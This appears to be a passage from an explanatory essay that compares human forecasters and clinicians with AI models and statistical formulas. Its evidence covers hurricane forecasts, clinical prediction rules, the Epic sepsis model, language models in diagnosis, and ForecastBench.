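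From 48 to 96 hours in both basins, the official errors lie between those of the corrected consensus and Google's model, as one would expect if forecasters started from the older guidance and moved partway towards the new model. CIRA (2026), a research institute at Colorado State University, reports that it and the Center are still working to add Google's model to the consensus blends, so forecasters in 2025 could see a model that the blends did not include. Over 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were only about as skilful as the best blends. Some of the skill that forecasters seemed to add to the blends in 2025 may therefore have come from Google's model.

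With hindsight, the forecasters should have moved further towards the model's track. But the model was in its first season of live forecasts, so a forecaster who adopted its track outright in August would have been deferring to a system with almost no operational record.

The average errors also leave open whether the official forecast is redundant. If mean errors approximate typical ones, Bates and Granger's formula gives the official two-day Atlantic forecast some weight alongside Google's only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.84 (41.4/49.2). For the four-day forecast in the eastern Pacific, the threshold is 0.73. The true correlations may well be that high, since the forecasters could see the model's track.

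### Wind speed and rapid intensification

The forecasters did better on wind speed. At 12 hours, their mean error in the Atlantic was 6.1 knots, against 7.1 for Google's model, and in the eastern Pacific it was 5.4 knots, against 6.3. The model was slightly more accurate in the Atlantic from 36 to 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters were more accurate throughout, with an error of 10.5 knots at 72 hours against the model's 12.9.

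The hardest and most dangerous cases are storms that strengthen suddenly. The Center defines rapid intensification as an increase of at least 30 knots in a storm's strongest winds in 24 hours. It happened 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025 and accounted for about 10% of all forecasts there. To score such forecasts, Cangialosi and colleagues divide the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. This excludes the many days when nobody forecast rapid intensification and none occurred, which would otherwise inflate every score. On this measure, the official forecasts of 2023 to 2025 beat the models available in real time in both basins, and they also caught a larger share of the events.

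This is the report's best evidence that hurricane forecasters add something to their models. But Google's model was available for only the last of those three seasons, so most of the comparison is with older guidance. In the eastern Pacific, some of the blends and regional hurricane models also had smaller wind errors than the forecasters at longer range, though in few cases.

A later study suggests that this human lead may not last. *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (商傳媒, Taiwan, November 2026) reports on a University at Albany test of Google's model on 385 storms worldwide between June 2022 and May 2026. The model predicted rapid intensification as reliably as the leading existing tools and raised fewer false alarms. Its forecasts beyond the first day were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters, a more modest result than the 2025 track errors suggest. The model also tended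 to underestimate how strong storms would become, and its probability ranges were too narrow.

The official forecasts had a similar weakness in 2025. Their five-day predictions of Atlantic wind speed were 8.8 knots too low on average, so an overseer would have to correct for this separately.

### The 2026 season

Google's lead on storm tracks grew in 2026. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model's track errors were smaller than the official forecast's, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed, and the corrected consensus was more accurate than both. The model was still ahead on tracks as of mid-October, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias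 Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026).

These figures are preliminary. The Center published its verification of 2025 at the end of March 2026, so its full results for 2026 are unlikely before next spring. The Atlantic will contribute little to them. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms there, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026). The model's 2026 record therefore comes mainly from the eastern Pacific, where it had already done best at long range.

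The choice between models mattered for Isaias, which struck Destin, in the Florida panhandle, in early October. The traditional physics-based models had favoured a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore further west, towards Louisiana. Lowry cites an analysis by the weather company HurriLab in which the main European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least a day too late, while Google's model predicted its time to within a few hours three days ahead. A forecaster who had averaged the two groups of models would have issued warnings partly for the wrong stretch of coast. But this was only one storm, and people tend to remember the storms that a new model predicted very well.

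### What the forecasters' written discussions add

Averages show how well forecasters used their information, but they don't show what that information was. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) looked for that information in the short discussion the Hurricane Center publishes with each forecast, explaining the forecaster's reasoning. In 2013, for example, a forecaster wrote of a feeling that Tropical Storm Dorian would weaken less than some of the models predicted.

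The researchers trained neural networks to predict how much a storm's wind would change over 24 hours. One version used 13 measurements of the storm and its surroundings, such as current wind, humidity and wind shear. Another also used the text of the discussion, without the table containing the official forecast. They trained the networks on storms from 2002 to 2019 and tested them on 1,150 cases from 2022 and 2023. When they averaged five networks of each kind, adding the discussions cut the mean error from 9.89 knots to 8.90. When they repeatedly resampled the storms, 95% of the estimated reductions fell between 0.32 and 1.70 knots.

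This is a redundancy test like the economists' regression, with text in place of the panel's number, and it shows that the text adds information to the 13 measurements. But those measurements are a weak baseline. On the 1,078 cases that also had an official forecast, the networks without text had an error of 10.07 knots, the networks with text 8.97 and the official forecast 7.69. The discussions therefore closed a little under half of the gap between a basic statistical model and the Center's own forecast. To show that forecasters add something to the best models, the researchers would have had to add the discussions to one of those models' forecasts.

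It is also unclear how much of the added information is human judgment. Forecasters publish the discussions about three hours after the measurements, so the discussions may include newer observations. They also often describe what other models predict and can state the official wind forecast in words. A version of the network that used only the discussions did only slightly worse when the numbers were removed from the text, but much worse when the sentences about intensity were removed. Adding the text also improved predictions in the larger group of discussions without phrases such as "I think", so the benefit didn't depend on forecasters voicing a personal opinion. Where forecasters did use such phrases, the text if anything made predictions worse, but there were too few cases to be sure.

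The benefit also depended on the kind of model. Without the text, a method based on decision trees was just as accurate as the networks, but adding a different encoding of the discussions reduced its error by only 0.39 knots. In separate networks for longer forecasts, the text cut the error from 15.32 knots to 13.44 at 48 hours, made almost no difference at 96 hours and increased the error at 120. The forecasters added less at longer range, as did the economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, though the shrinking number of storms with long records may also have contributed here.

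### Steadiness from one forecast to the next

Forecasters also try to keep their forecasts consistent from one update to the next. Accuracy scores don't measure this because they average errors without regard to their order. A forecast that is always 50 miles too far west gets the same score as one that swings between 50 miles west and 50 miles east, but only the second would lead a mayor to call an evacuation, cancel it and call it again.

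Cangialosi and colleagues measure the steadiness of track forecasts by how much the four-day and five-day forecasts change from one cycle to the next. Over 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts were steadier and more accurate than the main American, European and British models and the corrected consensus. A simpler blend was about as accurate as the official forecast but less steady. Lowry explains that forecasters prefer to adjust gradually until they are confident that a shift in the models is real, and that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its early tracks shifted far more.

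The more often a model's sudden jumps turn out to be right, the more accuracy forecasters lose by smoothing them out. Suppose a model moves its predicted landfall 60 miles east, and the storm will hit either the new spot or the old one. A cautious forecaster moves her prediction only 30 miles, so she will miss by 30 miles in either case. If half of such jumps are right, following the model all the way also produces an average miss of 30 miles, because it misses by 60 miles half the time. Caution then gives the public a steadier forecast with no loss of average accuracy. But if nine jumps in ten are right, following the model reduces the average miss to 6 miles, while the cautious forecaster still misses by 30. As models improve, forecasters should therefore follow their changes more quickly.

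Forecasts can also be kept steady without a person. The UK Met Office's forecasting system averages successive runs of the same model, partly to reduce swings from one forecast to the next, as Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) mention in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*. An overseer who wants a steadier forecast can have a program smooth the model's output and then measure how much accuracy is lost. People still have to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up, because that depends on what it costs to reverse an evacuation.

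### Blending AI with physics-based models

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also tested whether a blend of AI and physics-based models beats either alone. They used temperature forecasts for 130 sites around the UK, one to five days ahead, from November 2024 to January 2025. The physics-based model was the Met Office's detailed UK ensemble, and the AI model was an ensemble from the European weather centre. At each range, the blend gave 80% of the weight to the more accurate model and 20% to the other. The physics-based model was more accurate up to four days ahead and the AI model on the fifth day, but the blend beat both at every range. The researchers chose which model got the larger weight using the test period itself, which may make the blend look slightly better than it is. They found similar results for wind speed and for temperatures in July 2025.

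The gain came from combining models that make different mistakes. Blending the Met Office ensemble with the European centre's physics-based model also worked well. Blending the European centre's AI and physics-based models worked less well because their errors were too similar. One likely reason for the similarity is that most AI weather models are trained on, and start their forecasts from, estimates of the atmosphere's state that a physics-based model helped produce. Rasp and colleagues point out that the AI models inherit any biases in those estimates.

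Sop Nkuiate and colleagues got the best results when they calibrated the forecasts, blended them, and then calibrated the blend, as Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem would suggest.

In 2025 the corrected consensus lost to Google's model on Atlantic hurricane tracks at every range up to 96 hours, which can happen when a blend leaves out a model stronger than those it includes. In 2026 the consensus beat both Google's model and the forecasters on wind speed. The new blends that CIRA and the Hurricane Center are building will show whether the older models still improve track forecasts once Google's is included. If they do, forecasters will have to improve on a more accurate forecast than any they have been compared with so far.

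## Why do simple rules so often match or beat clinicians, and where do they fail?

Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, but a psychologist who predicts that a patient will recover, or a parole officer who predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, may never find out. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* gathered the few studies that had checked such predictions against outcomes. In nearly all of its 20 comparisons of experts with formulas, the formula did at least as well.

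Meehl distinguished two ways of combining facts to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone weighs the facts in her head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In statistical or "mechanical" prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a points score combines them. The distinction applies to any kind of facts, so a formula can include an interviewer's impression if the interviewer records it as a rating.

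In the 1960s, Lewis Goldberg ran one of the standard tests comparing a simple rule with clinicians, using the questionnaire scores of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals had diagnosed as either neurotic or psychotic. His formula added three of a patient's scores, subtracted two others and classified the patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. It was right about 70% of the time. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists who saw the same scores averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

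In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Science* that formulas had matched or beaten experts in virtually all of nearly 100 such studies. For a fair test, they required that both sides have the same information and that the formula be tested on cases that weren't used to fit it.

### Steady weights

The usual explanation is that people are good at choosing and recording the relevant facts but bad at combining them. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study of 193 patients with the cancer Hodgkin's disease. Doctors rated several features of each patient's biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on their ratings of the individual features did predict survival.

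Part of the trouble is inconsistency. A formula gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, while a person's weights wander with mood, fatigue and the previous case. Suppose a psychologist's ratings follow a steady policy plus random drift that has nothing to do with the outcome. Then

correlation of her ratings with the outcome = correlation of her policy with the outcome × √(share of the variation in her ratings that comes from the policy).

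If a clinician's policy alone would correlate 0.50 with the outcome, but drift accounts for a third of the variance in her ratings, the ratings correlate only 0.41 with it.

This suggests replacing the psychologist with a model of her judgment, a formula that a statistician fits to predict her ratings from the facts she saw. The formula uses only the average weight she gave each fact, yet it usually predicts the outcome better than she does. Dawes compared such models with the judges and with other formulas. The figures below are correlations with the outcome.

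| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

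For the random-weights column, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan drew the size of each weight at random and fixed only its direction, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. Surprisingly, these formulas on average did about as well as the models of the judges, or better. The judges' expertise seems to have been in knowing which facts mattered and in which direction, and their sense of how much each one mattered added little or nothing.

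The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with later success for only 23 of the 111 students. The committee had also already admitted these students, so the test left out the weakest applicants, whom the committee may have identified correctly.

### A worked score with equal weights

Dawes considers two applicants to graduate school. One has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other 680 and 3.7. Suppose the average applicant has a test score of 650, grades of 3.5 and a college rated 3 for selectivity, with standard deviations of 50, 0.2 and 1. Subtracting the average from each measure and dividing by its standard deviation puts all three on one scale, and the equal-weights score is the sum of the three results.

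| Applicant | Test score | Grades | College | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 750 → +2.0 | 3.3 → −1.0 | 3 → 0 | +1.0 |
| Second | 680 → +0.6 | 3.7 → +1.0 | 4 → +1.0 | +2.6 |

The second applicant ranks higher. Doubling the test's weight gives totals of 3.0 and 3.2, which leaves the order unchanged. The first applicant moves ahead only when the test has about two and a quarter times the weight of the others.

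A rule can generally come close to the ideal ranking without the ideal weights, provided its predictors all predict the outcome in the same direction. Suppose two predictors, X and Y, are uncorrelated. If one person counts X twice and Y once, and another counts X once and Y twice, their totals still correlate 0.80. If X and Y correlate 0.50, as test scores and grades might, the totals correlate 0.93.

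Estimating the ideal weights can also introduce error, because a regression on a small sample fits the accidents of that sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need about 15 or 20 past cases per predictor to match equal weights. The table roughly fits this estimate. Equal weights did better at predicting the students' grades, where there were 90 students and ten predictors, but clearly worse on the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases and 11 predictors. An organisation with thousands of records should therefore fit its weights, and one with fifty should probably weight its predictors equally.

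The crudest formula in Dawes's paper predicts whether couples are happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. In a sample of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they made love, and only two of the 30 happy ones did. Dawes and Corrigan had concluded that such predictions require only choosing the right variables and adding them up.

An equal-weights score only ranks cases, though. To turn it into a probability, an overseer has to look up how often the event happened in past cases with similar scores, the same relabeling that turned forecaster C into forecaster B.

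### How large is the advantage?

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in eight, which had no obvious feature in common. The full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

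A 2006 meta-analysis in *The Counseling Psychologist* compared predictions by mental health practitioners with predictions by formulas, using 67 studies spanning 56 years. Overall, the formulas were slightly more accurate, by about 0.12 of a standard deviation. In the most rigorous studies, using a formula raised accuracy by 13%.

Formulas tie with clinicians about as often as they beat them, so "match or beat" is the right description. If only one is to be used, a tie favors the formula because it is cheaper. But a tie is poor evidence that the clinician is redundant, because most of these studies compared the accuracy of the two without testing them in combination.

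Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when interview data were included, perhaps because vivid impressions distract them from duller facts that predict better. This finding counts against the objection that the studies deny clinicians the information they normally use, above all a conversation with the patient, but it covers only information that somebody wrote down for the study. Dawes claimed that clinicians had never won when both sides used "the same codable input variables", which doesn't cover cases where the clinician knows something that nobody has coded.

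Critics also complain that the researchers picked artificial tasks or poor judges. Dawes answered that in 25 years the critics had not produced better judges. In Goldberg's study, only five of the 29 psychologists beat the equal-weights formula, and none beat the fitted one. In another study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt. They were competent, averaging 74% correct, but only nine did better than a single ratio, assets divided by liabilities, which was right 80% of the time.

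A university dean raised a different objection, that the formula's correlation with later success was only about 0.4 and the committee's 0.2, and "twice nothing is nothing". The formula was weak, but that was no reason to prefer the committee, which was weaker. The formula accounted for 16% of the variation in later success (the square of its correlation), and the committee for 4%. Dawes doubted that anyone could predict most of the rest, because so much of a career depends on luck.

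### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. That person should overrule the equation, which has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

This is the same position the cloud-seeder was in. The example is so persuasive because the fact is easy to verify and its effect is almost certain. An observation like "He seemed tired at lunch" is harder to verify, and its effect is much less certain.

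Overriding a formula's yes-or-no predictions can easily lower accuracy. If a formula is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a clinician reverses it in ten cases chosen at random, she will on average spoil nine correct answers and fix one wrong one, and accuracy will fall to 82%. To break even, she has to choose cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, which is five times its usual error rate. A decisive fact such as a broken leg easily meets that standard, but a hunch has to be very good to do so.

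People too often think they have found such cases, as studies of hiring managers also suggest. Dawes attributes this partly to memory, since a striking exception is easier to remember than a hundred routine successes, and few clinicians keep a record of their own predictions that would correct the impression. He adds that some predictions bring about their own success. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly gives it worse service, gets a small tip and concludes that he is a good judge of customers.

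A formula's mistakes are also easy to see. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula and dropped it because it made obvious errors. The formula was wrong about 30% of the time, but the average psychologist was wrong 38% of the time. The hospital would have had to count both the formula's errors and the psychologists' errors to know whether dropping the formula helped.

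If the same broken-leg exception keeps recurring, it should become an input to the model. For example, if doctors repeatedly override a score because patients take blood thinners, the score should include blood thinner use.

### A rule for neck injuries

Emergency departments use many short rules of this kind. Doctors use the Canadian C-Spine Rule to decide whether an alert, stable adult needs a neck X-ray after an accident. The patient needs one if they are 65 or older, had a dangerous kind of accident or have tingling in the limbs. Otherwise, if the patient has at least one reassuring sign, such as having walked since the accident, the doctor checks whether they can turn their head 45 degrees each way. Patients who can do so don't need an X-ray.

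Ian Stiell and colleagues derived the rule from 8,924 patients at ten Canadian hospitals, of whom 151 had an important neck injury. Doctors recorded 20 standard findings before any X-ray. The researchers kept the findings that predicted injury and that two doctors would record the same way, then searched for the combination that caught every injury with the fewest X-rays. Because a rule chosen this way is bound to look good on the patients it came from, they then tested it on 8,283 new patients. Among the patients whom doctors had fully assessed, it caught 99.4% of the injuries.

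Glen Bandiera and colleagues compared the rule with doctors' own estimates for 6,265 patients, 64 of whom had an important injury. Each doctor estimated the probability of injury before any X-ray. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen injured patient is rated at higher risk than a randomly chosen uninjured one. Guessing would score 0.5; the doctors scored 0.85 and the rule 0.91.

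If the doctors had ordered X-rays for every patient they gave any chance of injury, they would have caught 92% of the injuries, compared with 100% for the rule. They would also have spared 54% of the uninjured patients an X-ray, compared with 44% for the rule. Using the rule would therefore find five more injuries but require X-rays for about 600 more uninjured patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of a missed broken neck, which most people would consider very large. The comparison probably makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, because the patients came from the research programme that produced it.

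The doctors' estimates of 0% were close to calibrated, since only about five in 3,350 such patients had an injury. But two doctors examining the same patient often disagreed about whether the risk of injury was zero, an inconsistency that a fixed rule removes. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

In a later trial with more than 11,000 patients at 12 hospitals, neck imaging fell from 62% to 53% of patients where staff adopted the rule, and rose from 53% to 59% at the other hospitals.

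Some medical rules do less well, however. *Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules versus Clinical Judgment* (2015) reviewed studies that tested rules and doctors on the same patients, and concluded that the rules were rarely superior. Often the rule or the doctors missed fewer cases only because they used a lower threshold for calling someone ill. Compared with psychologists reading questionnaire scores, doctors at a bedside may also have more information that hasn't been coded for a rule to use, which would help explain why the rules' lead is smaller here than in research in Meehl's tradition.

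### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic medical records, built a model that repeatedly calculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis from the hospital's own data. The model was a regression, so it belonged to the same family as Dawes's formulas. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic kept the details secret and few outsiders had tested it.

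In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. Epic had reported that the model separated septic patients from others with a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on the measure used for the neck rule, but Wong and colleagues found a score of 0.63.

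At the hospital's alert level, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the sepsis patients it flagged were already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

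That last figure is the closest to a test of added information, but with the roles reversed, since the humans were already acting and the test was how much the model added to what they knew. A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggests why it added so little. Using risk scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when the study counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to close to chance with only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Like the copying panel, the model appears to have reproduced judgments others had already made, by picking up the doctors' suspicions from their orders and tests.

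In 2022, Epic revised the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes address the faults that the Michigan researchers found. But a hospital that retrains the model effectively has a new one, and has to check it on its own later patients before relying on it.

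### Pooling doctors, and adding language models

Most studies in Meehl's tradition compare a formula with individual clinicians. Pooling several clinicians' judgments removes much of the random inconsistency that puts a single clinician at a disadvantage, so a formula's lead over a panel should be smaller. In a 2019 study by Michael Barnett and colleagues, individual doctors and trainees listed the right diagnosis in their top three for 62.5% of written cases, compared with 85.6% for pooled lists from groups of nine.

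Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, extended this to mixed groups of doctors and language models. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors, most of whom were still in training. Five language models from early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses per case.

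To pool the lists, the researchers gave a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, then multiplied the points by a weight for the source's accuracy. Suppose the weights are equal and a doctor lists a lung clot first and pneumonia second, one language model lists pneumonia first and the clot second, and another lists heart failure first and the clot second. The clot ranks first with 2 points, against 1.5 for pneumonia and 1 for heart failure, although only the doctor put it first.

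Four of the five language models were more accurate than the average doctor, and the pooled answers of all five beat 85% of the doctors. Even so, adding a single doctor improved the accuracy of every model, because the doctors and models made different mistakes. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor had included it 30% to 38% of the time, and a pooled list from five doctors had included it 55% to 65% of the time. The models tended to give the same answers even when they were wrong, so a second model was less useful as a check than a doctor.

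Pooling doctors' diagnoses also helped without a model. One doctor's list lacked the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, while the pooled list of five doctors lacked it in 22%. In the cases the pooled list missed, a language model found the right diagnosis only 17% to 32% of the time.

This is good evidence against deferring to the language models of early 2024. It is weaker evidence against deferring to those of late 2026, because the doctors added least to the most accurate model and today's models are far more accurate than any in the study. Zöller and colleagues also point out that the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones, so the gains in ordinary practice are probably smaller.

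### Doctors with an AI assistant

In Zöller and colleagues' study, a formula combined the doctors' answers with the language models', and the doctors never saw the models' answers. Hospitals more often show a doctor the AI's answer and let her decide. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

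Later trials changed how clinicians and AI worked together. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians and an AI system each assessed a case independently, and the system then summarized where they agreed and differed. Clinicians averaged 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The trial was too small to distinguish this score from those of clinicians with AI, but there was no sign that clinicians improved on the AI's score.

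Trials of AI-assisted diagnosis in 2026 had mixed results. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises the ALLIANCE trial, in which 82 doctors at seven hospitals diagnosed complex rheumatology cases before and after using either a certified AI system or ordinary search tools. Accuracy rose from 22% to 33% with the AI system and from 23% to 35% with search tools. Doctors using the AI system took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for those using search tools.

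The doctors with AI were as accurate as the others and took less than half the time, which is a real benefit in a busy clinic. Yesil Science nevertheless treats the speed as a danger, because quick answers may lead to confident mistakes. We would need the AI's own score on the same cases to know whether the doctors ignored good advice or received poor advice.

Across 42 studies up to June 2026, giving doctors a language model produced an average gain of 0.22 standard deviations, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). This means the average doctor with AI does better than about 59% of doctors without it. Most of these studies used simulated cases. The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, neither a plain answer nor a list of possible diagnoses reliably improved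 doctors' reading of radiology cases, though AI advice helped on average across all the forms tested.

These results fit Dawes's distinction between gathering facts and combining them. Doctors have information that language models lack, as the pooled lists showed, but a doctor who weighs an AI's opinion against her own is combining them in her head, which people do badly. She has rarely seen her own record beside the AI's, so she has little basis for choosing the weights. A formula can base them on past cases. The same disappointing pattern appears in many human–AI teams outside medicine.

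The widest gap between AI and doctors so far appeared in *Science* in October 2026. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors, one each to propose diagnoses, choose tests, watch costs, check the work and look for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right about 83% of the time, compared with about 36% for doctors who were free to look things up.

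One patient in the study had fallen repeatedly, bruised easily and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated a possible nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums with their stomach surgery and the lack of fruit in their diet, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

The doctors were generalists, as ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) notes, and in practice they would refer many such patients to a specialist. A panel of doctors with pooled diagnoses would also have done better, given how much pooling reduced misses in Zöller and colleagues' data. Neither referral nor pooling is likely to close a gap of 47 percentage points. But the system still failed on about 52 of the 304 cases, and whether the doctors are redundant depends on how many of those they solved.

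## Can models beat a crowd of skilled forecasters?

Most of the doctors and psychologists in the studies of clinical prediction had never tracked the accuracy of their own predictions. By contrast, the organisers of forecasting tournaments ask hundreds of questions about elections, wars and prices, compare everyone's probabilities with what happened, and pool the forecasts of the people who did best. That pool is the hardest human benchmark for a model to beat, because selection has removed the weak judges and averaging has removed much of the random error that gave formulas their advantage over individual clinicians.

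### From political experts to superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then spent two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's budget deficit would grow, shrink or stay about the same. On average, the experts did little better than someone who assigned each answer a one-third probability. Rules that extrapolated recent trends beat them. By Tetlock's estimate, even the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the trend rules explained 25% to 30% and more elaborate statistical models explained 47%.

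The results in politics therefore looked much like those in psychiatry. But Tetlock had compared the formulas with individual experts, whose accuracy varied. Those who borrowed from many theories and changed their minds tended to do better than those who explained everything with one big idea. A tournament might find more people of the first kind.

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set up such a tournament for teams of university researchers. *Compromising improves forecasting* describes about 1,600 participants in the first two years, each of whom had to forecast at least 25 of several hundred geopolitical questions and could update their answers as events unfolded. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers and others, won the tournament.

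The Project trained only some participants, and had some work in teams and others alone. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that people in teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. After the first year, the Project moved its top 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They became about 50% more accurate in the second year, but they got better colleagues and a flattering title at the same time as they put in extra effort, so it's hard to say which made the difference.

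The Project also pooled its forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and extremized the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). With all its methods combined, it beat the plain average of a control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. In 2024, Hauenstein and colleagues questioned the gains from teams and training, so selection and pooling may account for more of the improvement than first appeared.

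### Crowds and epidemiological models

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Nikos Bosse and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and volunteers to make weekly forecasts of cases and deaths in Germany and Poland up to four weeks ahead. They compared the pooled forecasts with an ensemble of the models that research groups were submitting at the time, using a score that penalises both wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11% smaller than the ensemble's for cases but 26% larger for deaths.

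The difference makes sense because deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can learn, while cases depend on whether people stay home and governments close schools. Someone who reads the news may see such changes coming before they appear in the data.

Thomas McAndrew and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding human forecasts to an ensemble of models made it more accurate. In the United States in the first half of 2021, the combination was more accurate than the models alone for cases and about as accurate for deaths. The crowd therefore added information about cases but apparently little about deaths over the same weeks of the epidemic.

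These crowds were mostly not superforecasters, and the models had no information beyond the statistics they were fitted to. A language model can also read the news, which removes one of the crowd's main advantages.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with the median of superforecasters' forecasts. The benchmark has two kinds of questions. A program generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events.

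In early 2026 the humans were clearly ahead. In March the institute introduced the Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions at the time, and the best AI system scored 75.8. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI's mean squared error was about 50% higher.

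By July the gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The best, from the start-up Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

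The "statistically indistinguishable" results differ between systems. The institute tested each system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. If so, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time for Cassi's system and about 15% of the time for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily produce results like those of xAI and Google DeepMind, so the case for parity is stronger for Cassi. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

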